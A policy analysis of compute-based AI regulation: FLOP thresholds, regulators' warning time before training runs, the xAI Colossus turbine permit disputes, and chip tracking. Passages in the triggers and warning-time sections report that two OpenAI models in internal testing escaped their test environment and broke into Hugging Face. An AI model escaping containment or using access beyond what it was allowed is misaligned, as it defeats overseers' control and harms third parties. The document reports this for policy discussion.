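David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller companies and independent developers, and so help the richest laboratories, which can most easily absorb the cost. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much.

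Both descriptions of leading models can be true, because a company may do one enormous run and then release several smaller models, some of which learn from the large one. Sacks's figure fits the largest runs, since Epoch AI already put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. McCandlish was describing most of what one company released. His figure matters more for a law that applies to released models, and by that figure the 10²⁵ threshold is much less than a hundred times too low.

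Sacks is right that a startup can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At the roughly $2 an hour implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the run costs about $14 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at the same rate, which far fewer companies can afford.

Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, so whether it would apply to startups depends on how it defines a large developer. Under California's revenue test, a startup would not become a large developer however many models it trained above 10²⁵. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a threshold of 10²⁵ alone than against one combined with a company test. The objection would regain some force if legislators later weakened the company test, or if large developers passed the requirements on to startups that build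 on their models. In Europe, the 10²⁵ threshold already applies to companies of any size.

### Two problems that pull in opposite directions

Growing clusters and the falling compute needs of capable models both make fixed thresholds outdated, but they call for opposite corrections. A fixed cluster threshold covers more and more sites that are nowhere near the frontier as clusters grow, which is a reason to raise it. But developers are also learning to get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed threshold for training runs misses more and more capable models, which is a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 could be matched with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

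Fast construction accounts for only the first problem, the growth of clusters. If every data centre took five years to build, developers would still improve their training methods, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would still miss more of their models each year. The 122 days it took to build Colossus are therefore almost no evidence about the second problem, and they don't help decide whether the threshold should stay at 10²⁶ or be lowered to 10²⁵.

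A threshold based on cluster size would place Anthropic among the world's largest users of compute, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run would miss most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle site, which could complete a run of that size in less than four days at 40% utilisation if all its chips worked together. Much of the compute presumably goes to inference, experiments and training runs for models that the company doesn't release.

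Fast construction has one limited effect on run thresholds. Larger clusters shorten a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and let more companies do one, so more models may exceed the threshold. That partly offsets the effect of better methods. The 2026 Claude models suggest that better methods have the larger effect, at least for the models that one leading company chooses to release.

### Triggers based on companies or capabilities

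One response is to regulate the company rather than the model. A developer's security, internal testing and incident handling affect all its models, including those it never releases. A company-based threshold would cover the Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP without arguments over how to count their training compute. It would also be more stable, since a company's status changes less often than the size of its latest training run.

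A company threshold based on revenue can miss newcomers. A threshold based on the size of a training run would have caught xAI in 2024, when the company was young but its run was enormous, though it misses small models from established developers. California imposes most of its duties only on companies that meet both thresholds, so a company that falls below either one avoids them. Legislators could instead apply the main duties to any developer whose training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its revenue, and to large developers from 10²⁵ FLOP. This would have covered xAI before it had customers, would cover most of Anthropic's models now, and would exempt a startup that spends $14 million on a training run. It would still miss a startup that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

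A company test could also use a measure that rises earlier than revenue, such as annual spending on compute or the total compute a company owns or rents. The second would restore part of what the order's cluster threshold did. Either measure would have identified xAI while it was still filling the factory, and neither depends on who owns the chips or whether they are all in one building. Both would also cover companies that hold many chips but train no models, such as cloud providers, so the rule would have to distinguish them from companies that do train models.

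The other alternative is to set the trigger by what a model can do, which is what regulators ultimately care about. A capability trigger wouldn't need updating whenever training methods improved. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced SB 53, opposed relying on compute more strongly than the draft did. According to the article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the report's view was that focusing purely on training compute was not the best way to choose which companies to regulate, partly because the compute that AI needs keeps changing.

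A model's capabilities can't be tested until it has been trained, and on a cluster like Colossus 2 the training may take only days. Compute is a worse measure of danger, but developers can calculate it, and regulators can ask for it, before training starts. The European rules already combine the two measures to some extent. They use compute to decide which models get attention first, and other evidence can then add or remove a model. The Commission would still depend largely on developers for test results.

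An incident in July 2026 raised a related question about when a law should start to apply. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California told reporters that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A month later OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to have developers monitor them for serious incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Changing a FLOP threshold wouldn't have met this request, because it concerns a model's stage of development and its behavior.

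California has since gone further in that direction. On 18 November, the governor's office published a review's recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order the shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. That limit would depend on what a company is doing with AI, so it would not have to depend on the company's revenue or the size of a particular training run.

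These recommendations are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. If the legislature applied baseline standards to every developer, they would cover a company like xAI from its first day, regardless of how many chips or how much revenue it had, though the state would still have to find out that the company was building something.

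## How much warning does a regulator get?

A report to a regulator is useful only if it arrives while the regulator can still change something. A regulator that first heard of Colossus from the public announcement on 5 June 2024 would have had 47 days until training started, assuming Musk's date is right, and 89 days until all 100,000 chips were running. It would get much more warning of a new campus and much less of a new training run on an existing cluster.

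### Adding up the warning time

Warning time is the time between the first sign an overseer could act on and the event it wants to influence. It can be written as a sum:

warning time = build time left after the first sign + run time + testing before release − delay before the regulator learns of the sign and can act

The testing period counts as warning time only if the regulator mainly cares about the model's release. If it worries about someone stealing the model, or about what the model might do inside the company, it needs to act by the end of the training run. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing.

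A regulator that wanted to act before xAI completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have had 118 days from the announcement, before subtracting any delay. Building the rest of the cluster took 89 days, and the run would take 29 days on the full cluster at 40% utilisation. The 118 days slightly overstate the warning because training can start before the last chips arrive. If xAI had spread one run over its chips as they came online, it could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP around 18 September, 105 days after the announcement. If the regulator only needed to act before Grok 3's release in mid-February 2025, it would have had up to four and a half months beyond the 118 days. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that extra time went into testing and how much into further training.

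The table does the same sum for other cases, leaving out testing and delay.

| Case | First sign | Build time left | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Public announcement, June 2024 | 89 days | 29 days | 118 days |
| Colossus 1 | Private talks in Memphis, early March 2024 | 183 days | 29 days | 212 days |
| Colossus 2 | First work on the site | 233 days | 11 days | 244 days |
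| New Carlisle | Land clearing | 500 days | 10 days | 510 days |
| Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 | Public announcement, May 2026 | 26 days | 11 days | 37 days |
| New run on Colossus 2 today | None | 0 | 2 days | 2 days |

For sites still under construction, build time ends when the first large block of chips starts working. A regulator that cared only about the full gigawatt at New Carlisle would have had 25 months of warning, but Amazon's customer could start a large training run before then.

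Other estimates for new campuses are similar. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major project typically takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the planning and land permits that come before approval, so the first paperwork may appear even earlier. The paper's estimate for the first phase at Abilene is 13 months, three fewer than Epoch AI's, probably because its count ends when the site had power and Epoch AI's ends when the chips were working.

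Build time provides nearly all of the warning for a new campus, but only before the first training run. Once the cluster exists, its owner can start another run without building anything, and the regulator has only the length of that run to notice and respond. Fast construction shortens the warning before a cluster's first run, and growth in cluster size shortens it before every later run. A regulator that wants to influence particular runs therefore has to learn about them from the developer's plans.

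### Notice periods in the rules

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 came closest to requiring companies to disclose their plans. According to the text in the Federal Register, companies would have emailed the department by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, listing any large training run or cluster they planned for the following six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. They would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

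Six months is longer than xAI took to build Colossus, so the rule could have worked there if it had been in force. xAI had a site and a target date in March 2024. If it was also planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP by then, it would have had to report the plan on 15 April, nine days before the new road appeared and 140 days before the full cluster was online.

But if xAI had settled its plans just after 15 April, its first notice would have been due on 15 July, a week before Musk said training began. One correction and one round of follow-up questions could have added another 51 days, even if the department had replied instantly each time. In that case, the department would have received complete answers on 4 September, two days after all the chips were online and about four weeks before the end of a 10²⁶-operation training run.

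A company that rents its chips could do much more between two reporting dates. Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026 and was probably using the site by 1 June. If it had no such plan on 15 April, a rule like this would have required its first report on 15 July. In the six weeks from 1 June to 15 July, the cluster could have completed four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at 40% utilisation.

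The EU's AI Act has a shorter deadline, but it depends on what the developer knows. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition is meant to cover planned training. According to *Recital 112* of the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and developers reserve compute in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

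This reasoning still holds for most large runs, because preparing the data and testing the method on smaller models takes time however fast the cluster is. It is weaker for a developer with spare capacity, which can decide on a run and start it the same day. If such a developer started a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the first 100,000 chips at Colossus and sent its notice two weeks later, the run would be about half done by then. On Colossus 2, the run would have ended 12 days before the notice.

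The developer could also claim that it didn't know until late in the run that the model would pass the threshold. The Commission would probably need the developer's internal plans to disprove this.

Article 52 does not require the developer to pause while the Commission reads the notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote a definition that excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so a company with no plan to release a model could argue that it owes no notice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If xAI was offering Grok 3 in Europe before the 2025 date, its deadline falls almost two and a half years after the model's launch.

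California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their plans. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries can cover unreleased models, but a run on Colossus 2 could finish most of a quarter before the next summary is due.

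| Rule | Does it cover plans? | When notice is due | When notice could come after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US rule, never in force | Yes, for the next six months | Next quarterly date | If the developer plans and finishes the run between two dates |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the developer knows the model will pass the threshold | Within two weeks | If the developer decides late and the run takes less than two weeks |
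| California, SB 53 | No | At release, after an incident, or about every three months | In the ordinary case |

California's schedule makes more sense if the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy, which is how *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on the law, describes it. That evidence can be useful after a training run has ended, but the law shouldn't be counted as a warning system.

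### The turbines in Memphis

These calculations assume a regulator that acts as soon as it can. The best record of how a real regulator dealt with a builder this fast concerns air pollution. Gas turbine generators powered part of Colossus, and Taft (2025), reporting for WIRED, attributes the project's speed partly to them. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The Shelby County Health Department enforces the air-quality rules in Memphis.

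In July 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county for its records on the site. A county attorney replied on 1 August that the county had no permit applications for the address and no notes of any meeting about xAI. On 26 August, Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024), in *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, told the county's health officer that xAI had installed at least 18 turbines totaling about 100 MW of capacity. They had counted the turbines in commercial satellite images, and the model of the largest was visible from the edge of the property.

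The legal dispute was about whether xAI could run portable turbines for 364 days without a permit. Pearson and colleagues took the 364 days as a reference to an exemption in the federal Clean Air Act for "nonroad engines", which can cover portable machines that stay at a site for less than a year. But the exemption excludes engines covered by federal emission standards for new equipment. Those standards apply to turbines with a fuel input above 10 million British thermal units an hour, and each of the four largest turbines in Memphis used about 155 million. Pearson and colleagues asked the county to order the turbines off until xAI had a permit, as the county had done with another company in 2021.

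The letter is dated one week before Musk announced that all 100,000 chips were online. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, and xAI kept adding them. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, notified xAI that it intended to sue. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice before such a suit (Fortune, 2025), twice as long as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP took on the original cluster.

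The county announced a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, 310 days after the letter. By then, xAI had doubled the number of chips and released Grok 3. The company had installed 35 turbines in all, and *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025) reports that a satellite image from the day before the announcement showed at least 24 on the site. Environmental groups appealed the permit two weeks later, *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports.

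### The same dispute in Southaven

xAI then did much the same thing on a larger scale across the state line. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its main power plant is in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the Mississippi environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines there would be exempt, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP's complaint, the company installed turbines between August and December 2025.

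The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Thermal drone footage showed some still running nearly two weeks later, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is not a neutral source, because it represents the NAACP in the suit filed in April 2026, but anyone can check what the footage shows.

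The number of turbines kept rising during the dispute.

| Date | Site | Turbines counted | Source of the count | With an air permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | at least 18 | Satellite images | 0 |
| April 2025 | Memphis | more than 30 | Thermal images | 0 |
| July 2025 | Memphis | at least 24 | Satellite image | 15 |
| April 2026 | Southaven | at least 27 | NAACP complaint | 0 |
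| June 2026 | Southaven | 57 | Court filings | 0 |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | State regulator | 0 |

The June figure comes from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The July figure was more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, according to Gaffney's *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*. By then the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW.

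In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side and have it dismissed. It argued in its filing that the NAACP was threatening national security by "seeking to shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations, the Mississippi Free Press reported. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The government could hardly have made that argument in August 2025, before the first chips at Colossus 2 were running. Acting late therefore had a second disadvantage, because a powerful customer was relying on the site by the time the court considered the case.

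At the end of July 2026, SpaceXAI agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines. Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports that the company tied the removals to the opening of a permanent 1.2 GW power plant. Removals were to begin in August 2026 and finish by July 2027, according to Begeek's *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027* (2026). If the company keeps to this schedule, the last turbines will leave almost two years after the first arrived.

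The court sided with the NAACP twice in October, refusing the Justice Department's request on 19 October and xAI's motion to dismiss the case on 30 October. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Judge Debra M. Brown rejected the argument that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the state had told xAI they were exempt but held that this advice didn't bind the court. By then Colossus 2 had been running for more than a year, long enough for its first block of chips alone to complete over thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

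Mississippi's permit board has since ruled for the company as well, upholding a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the plant on 10 November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. But the state also alleges that a SpaceXAI subsidiary started building a data centre in Southaven without the necessary water permits. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026) reports that the company is cooperating to resolve the matter. The fines could reach $6.1 million, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026).

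Fines on this scale are small compared with the cost of delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, or $1.5 million per day of delay. At that rate, the possible water fines equal about four days of delay at a 100 MW site, and Colossus 2 is many times larger.

The Clean Air Act penalties could be much larger. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Those turbines can generate 495 MW, and delaying that much capacity would cost roughly $7.5 million a day by the same estimate. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that even the maximum fine might not have made waiting for a permit worthwhile.

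### What carries over to AI

In the Memphis case, outsiders counted the turbines within about three months of their arrival and sent the county the evidence and a legal argument. Nearly all of the delay came after that, because officials in both states held that the turbines didn't need permits rather than because they failed to keep up. The case therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a regulator tries hard to stop a fast builder, since neither the county nor the state did.

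It does show how large the last term in the sum can be. The 310 days between the letter and the permit are longer than the warning in every case in the first table except New Carlisle. With a delay that long, it would have made little difference whether the regulator learned of Colossus in March or in June.

An AI regulator would have a harder job than the health department, which had a permit requirement that applied before installation and the power to order machines off. SB 53 gives regulators no comparable power to stop a training run, and the proposed US rule would have required only reports. Training runs are also harder to detect than turbines, which are visible from the road, loud enough to disturb neighbours, and obvious in a thermal image. The company's undercount of its own turbines is also a bad sign for rules that rely on what developers declare about the chips inside a building.

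Late enforcement is also less useful for AI than for pollution. Removing a turbine after two years still stops its pollution, but switching off a cluster does not affect the models already trained on it.

In other respects, an AI regulator could do better than the air regulators did. The dispute in both states came from an old exemption for portable engines, and a new AI law need not include a similar one. A national regulator might also not share local officials' reasons for welcoming the project. But the Justice Department's intervention suggests that a national government can have strong reasons of its own to keep a cluster running.

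### Orders, money and power as earlier signs

A regulator could get more than 122 days of warning, because a developer must find money, chips, a site and a source of power before work starts on a frontier-scale cluster. The private talks in Memphis in early March came 212 days before xAI could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, almost twice as long as the time from the announcement. xAI presumably arranged some of its chips and money even earlier. But a regulator can use these preparations as warning only if it has a right to know about them and can tell what they mean.

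Chip orders should be the earliest useful sign, since large orders took months or years to arrive in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips typically arrive at the end of construction, so an order placed before the work begins could give more than a year's warning of a new campus. None of the rules in the earlier table gives a regulator access to a supplier's domestic orders. The records could have misled even a regulator with access, because Tesla, a car company, had ordered some of the chips that xAI received.

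Financing also gives regulators less warning than one might expect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that debt-funded projects often have to secure their funding in advance, so lenders know of them early. But xAI, which was still private in 2024, announced its $6 billion round only in late May, a month after work on the site had begun. People outside the negotiations could have seen the road before they learned of the funding.

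Requests for grid power are the most promising sign of a large campus. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, has to approve supplies above 100 MW in Memphis, so it was in a position to know about Colossus before the public heard of the full request. The proposed reporting rule applied only to companies that build clusters or train models, so it would not have required a utility to report anything. Adding such a duty would be fairly simple, but it would miss a builder that generates its own power. Gaffney reports that xAI brought turbines to Southaven because the grid couldn't deliver power on the company's timeline.

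Turbine permits could cover part of that gap. An application for a permanent plant is public and comes before construction, but both Colossus sites got their first power without one because portable turbines were exempt. If Judge Brown's ruling in the smog case stands, companies will have to apply before they install similar turbines in Mississippi, and anyone reading the applications would learn of a new site earlier. The air regulator would still have no duty to tell anyone who works on AI.

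The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the Commerce Department's survey and proposed rule, gave the government the broadest right to information of any of these texts. It let the government subpoena records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The department could have used such powers to ask Nvidia, the utility or xAI itself about Colossus in March 2024. But it first had to know whom to ask, and its survey that January went only to companies it had already identified.

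Requiring buyers to report large chip orders when they place them would solve that problem for new clusters. The requirement would apply whether the chips go to a converted factory or a new campus, and whether the site uses the grid or its own turbines. But it would give no warning of a new training run on chips a company already has.

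## Can a country keep track of compute that appears in months?

Chip orders could give a government early notice of a new cluster, because the seller knows the buyer, the number of chips and the planned delivery date. But the main American rules and bills on tracking chips concern exports, and most chips stay in the country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

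### From the factory to the rack

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Hidden buildings may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a regulator who looks only for very large buildings could miss a training run spread over many small ones. Chip output is easier to monitor because few companies make the chips.

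Fast construction strengthens this argument because buildings now fill with chips quickly. Nvidia says xAI started training in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months. According to Epoch AI, by late 2025 the company had more than 50,000 new Nvidia processors running "within weeks" of getting access to the buildings.

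Getting the chips usually takes longer than installing them. CoreWeave ordered $100 million of H100s in the summer of 2022 and offered them to customers in the first quarter of 2023. The H100 was new then, so the wait may not have been typical. But in 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy 400,000 GB200 processors for its Abilene site. In April 2026, Oracle hadn't finished installing that many.

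Chips leave records at each step on the way to a cluster.

| Step | What the record shows | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Buyer, type and number of chips, planned delivery | Buyer and chip designer |
| Manufacture | How many chips are coming | TSMC for logic and packaging; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory |
| Sale | Immediate customer, often a server maker | Chip designer, such as Nvidia |
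| Assembly and delivery | Servers shipped and their delivery address | Server maker and carrier; customs at a border |
| Installation | Chips present at a site | Owner or operator |
| Rental | Tenant, number of chips and dates | Cloud provider |

Manufacturing records are the hardest to avoid. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale. But these records don't show where a chip will end up. Installation records show its location, but by then it may be too late to act. An order can include both the number of chips and their destination, if the buyer has chosen a site and has to name it.

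Delivery records are likely to give less and less warning, because idle chips are expensive. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 50,000 chips sitting idle until a building is ready tie up $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Epoch AI therefore assumes that by the end of 2025, CoreWeave was receiving its chips only about five weeks before it needed them.

The sale record can also name a server maker instead of the chips' final owner, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer. Nvidia evidently has some idea where the chips go next, since it tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. A government could ask for that information broken down by customer.

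### How far public data gets

Without these records, outsiders can estimate the total fairly well but know much less about particular clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them.

The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million. In the same unit, according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14.3 million at the end of 2025, or 71% of the total. Adding its estimates of 550,000 for xAI and 850,000 for CoreWeave gives 15.7 million.

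Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips rather than following individual chips to their owners. For Nvidia's largest customers, it took analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, checked them against what the companies spent, and converted the shares into numbers of chips. For xAI, it used its own estimates of the two Colossus sites. The ownership data therefore couldn't have revealed Colossus to anyone who didn't already know about it.

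The remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents consist of 1.12 million that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million with other owners. That is as much compute as 45 clusters the size of the first Colossus, but it isn't necessarily hidden. Many of the other owners are probably ordinary cloud companies too small for Epoch AI to list separately, some backed by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI also counts Tesla among the other owners, although Tesla has published its own figure of 120,000 H100-equivalents.

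Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very generous, because a cluster near that size would require one owner to hold nearly all the missing chips in one place.

Smuggled chips may be a large part of the missing compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies. China may have received more Nvidia compute through smuggling in those two years than it has bought officially since 2022.

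Errors in the total are also large compared with a single cluster. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is 5% of the world's compute and ten times the compute of the first Colossus. If the 20.2 million figure dates from before the correction, the true remainder is closer to 3.5 million.

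Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The other 4 to 8 million, at least as many as had no named owner, were still on their way from the seller to a working rack. These chips would appear in sales records but not in a satellite survey of finished data centres.

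The 20.2 million figure is now badly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100-equivalents must have been sold that year. It also finds that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If 2026 follows that trend, the total will be around 50 million by the end of December. Google's supplier Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

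### What governments count

Governments already collect some of the relevant information, but mostly for other purposes, such as export control or energy policy. The table shows how the main measures, two of which are only proposals, would deal with a cluster like Colossus.

| Measure | What it counts | How often | Would it show a new Colossus before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licences | Advanced chips going to certain countries | Before shipment | Not in the United States |
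| Chip Security Act (bill) | Whether exported chips have been diverted | Depends on the method chosen | Not in the United States |
| US cloud identity rule (proposed January 2024) | Foreign customers and some of their training runs | When a customer signs up or trains a covered model | Not if the user is American or owns the chips |
| Trade statistics | Imports of chips and computers | Monthly | Only as part of a national total |
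| US survey of commercial buildings | Energy use in a sample of buildings | Every few years | No |
| EU data-centre reporting | Power capacity, energy and water use | Yearly | Usually not |
| China's official totals | National computing capacity | At intervals | Not to outsiders |

An American company needs a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The licence application can be a very early sign of a cluster abroad, because it names the buyer and comes before the shipment. Nvidia, for example, had licences to sell H200s to China in early 2026 but hadn't shipped any by the end of January. Export licensing gave no such sign of Colossus, because xAI didn't need a licence to install chips in Memphis.

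The smuggling estimates show how many chips can escape a licensing system after leaving the seller. In 2026 the US Justice Department accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. An official could find such a gap by comparing the seller's records with a count on site.

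The Chip Security Act is meant to close such gaps. It would require a way to check where exported chips are, through inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The final text is expected this month.

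*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism that helps verify whether a chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern". A company that legally assembled 100,000 chips in a friendly country would therefore pass the test, and the rule might never bring the new cluster to anyone's attention.

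Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors give little notice. A fast builder can also finish a new cluster between two audits, before inspectors have a chance to notice it.

Identity checks on cloud customers could reveal the foreign user of an American cluster, which an export licence can't. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. But the proposal applied only to foreign customers, so it wouldn't have covered xAI in 2024 or Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 in 2026.

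Chinese companies can also rent chips outside China. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow this, subject to customer screening and restrictions on use. A chip could stay in Malaysia, as its licence requires, while a company in Beijing trained a model on it.

Trade statistics are among the most frequently published official figures. For example, a Federal Reserve (2026) analysis uses monthly data on AI-related imports. But the product codes are broad, and World Trade Atlas cautions that they can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Customs officers see individual shipments, including the importer's name, but one shipment doesn't show how many chips the buyer will eventually connect.

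Energy surveys are slower still. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures on cooling towers come from an American survey of commercial buildings in 2018, whose results came out in 2022. The Energy Information Administration, which runs that survey, tried to collect data faster in early 2024 by ordering cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use every month. It dropped the requirement within weeks, after a mining company and a trade group sued.

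The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report every year. That is enough power for only about 350 H100s, so a cluster like Colossus would easily qualify. But each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 May, so a site that opens in January may not have to report for 16 months. The reports include energy, water and the size of the facility, but not its AI chips or who is using them.

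China's industry ministry publishes national totals for computing capacity, and in 2025 it set out a plan to give public computing resources common identifiers and connect them. The government may know far more about individual sites than it publishes. Outsiders don't agree even on the national total, the subject of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips. In October it estimated from customs records that about 10% had ended up in China. The two figures measure different things, but they show how much an estimate can depend on the method. The Federal Reserve analysis leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because too little is known about the clusters there.

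### Objections to tracking chips

The chip industry's main objection is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements. His account is unconfirmed, because they put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Still, Foster was working with them on the technical details, and it would be odd for him to invent an answer that Nvidia could deny.

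A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, since a reply can't travel faster than light. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart explain that someone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. They consider physical inspections ready for use now, though inspectors would need access to the building and probably cameras to make sure no chips were removed after the count.

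A domestic register of orders could work without location signals, because American companies have no export ban to evade. It would also cost little compared with inspections. If every buyer of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents had to report, the roughly 13 million sold in 2025 could have produced at most about 1,300 reports, and fewer if large buyers combined their orders. Five companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment would handle much of the paperwork.

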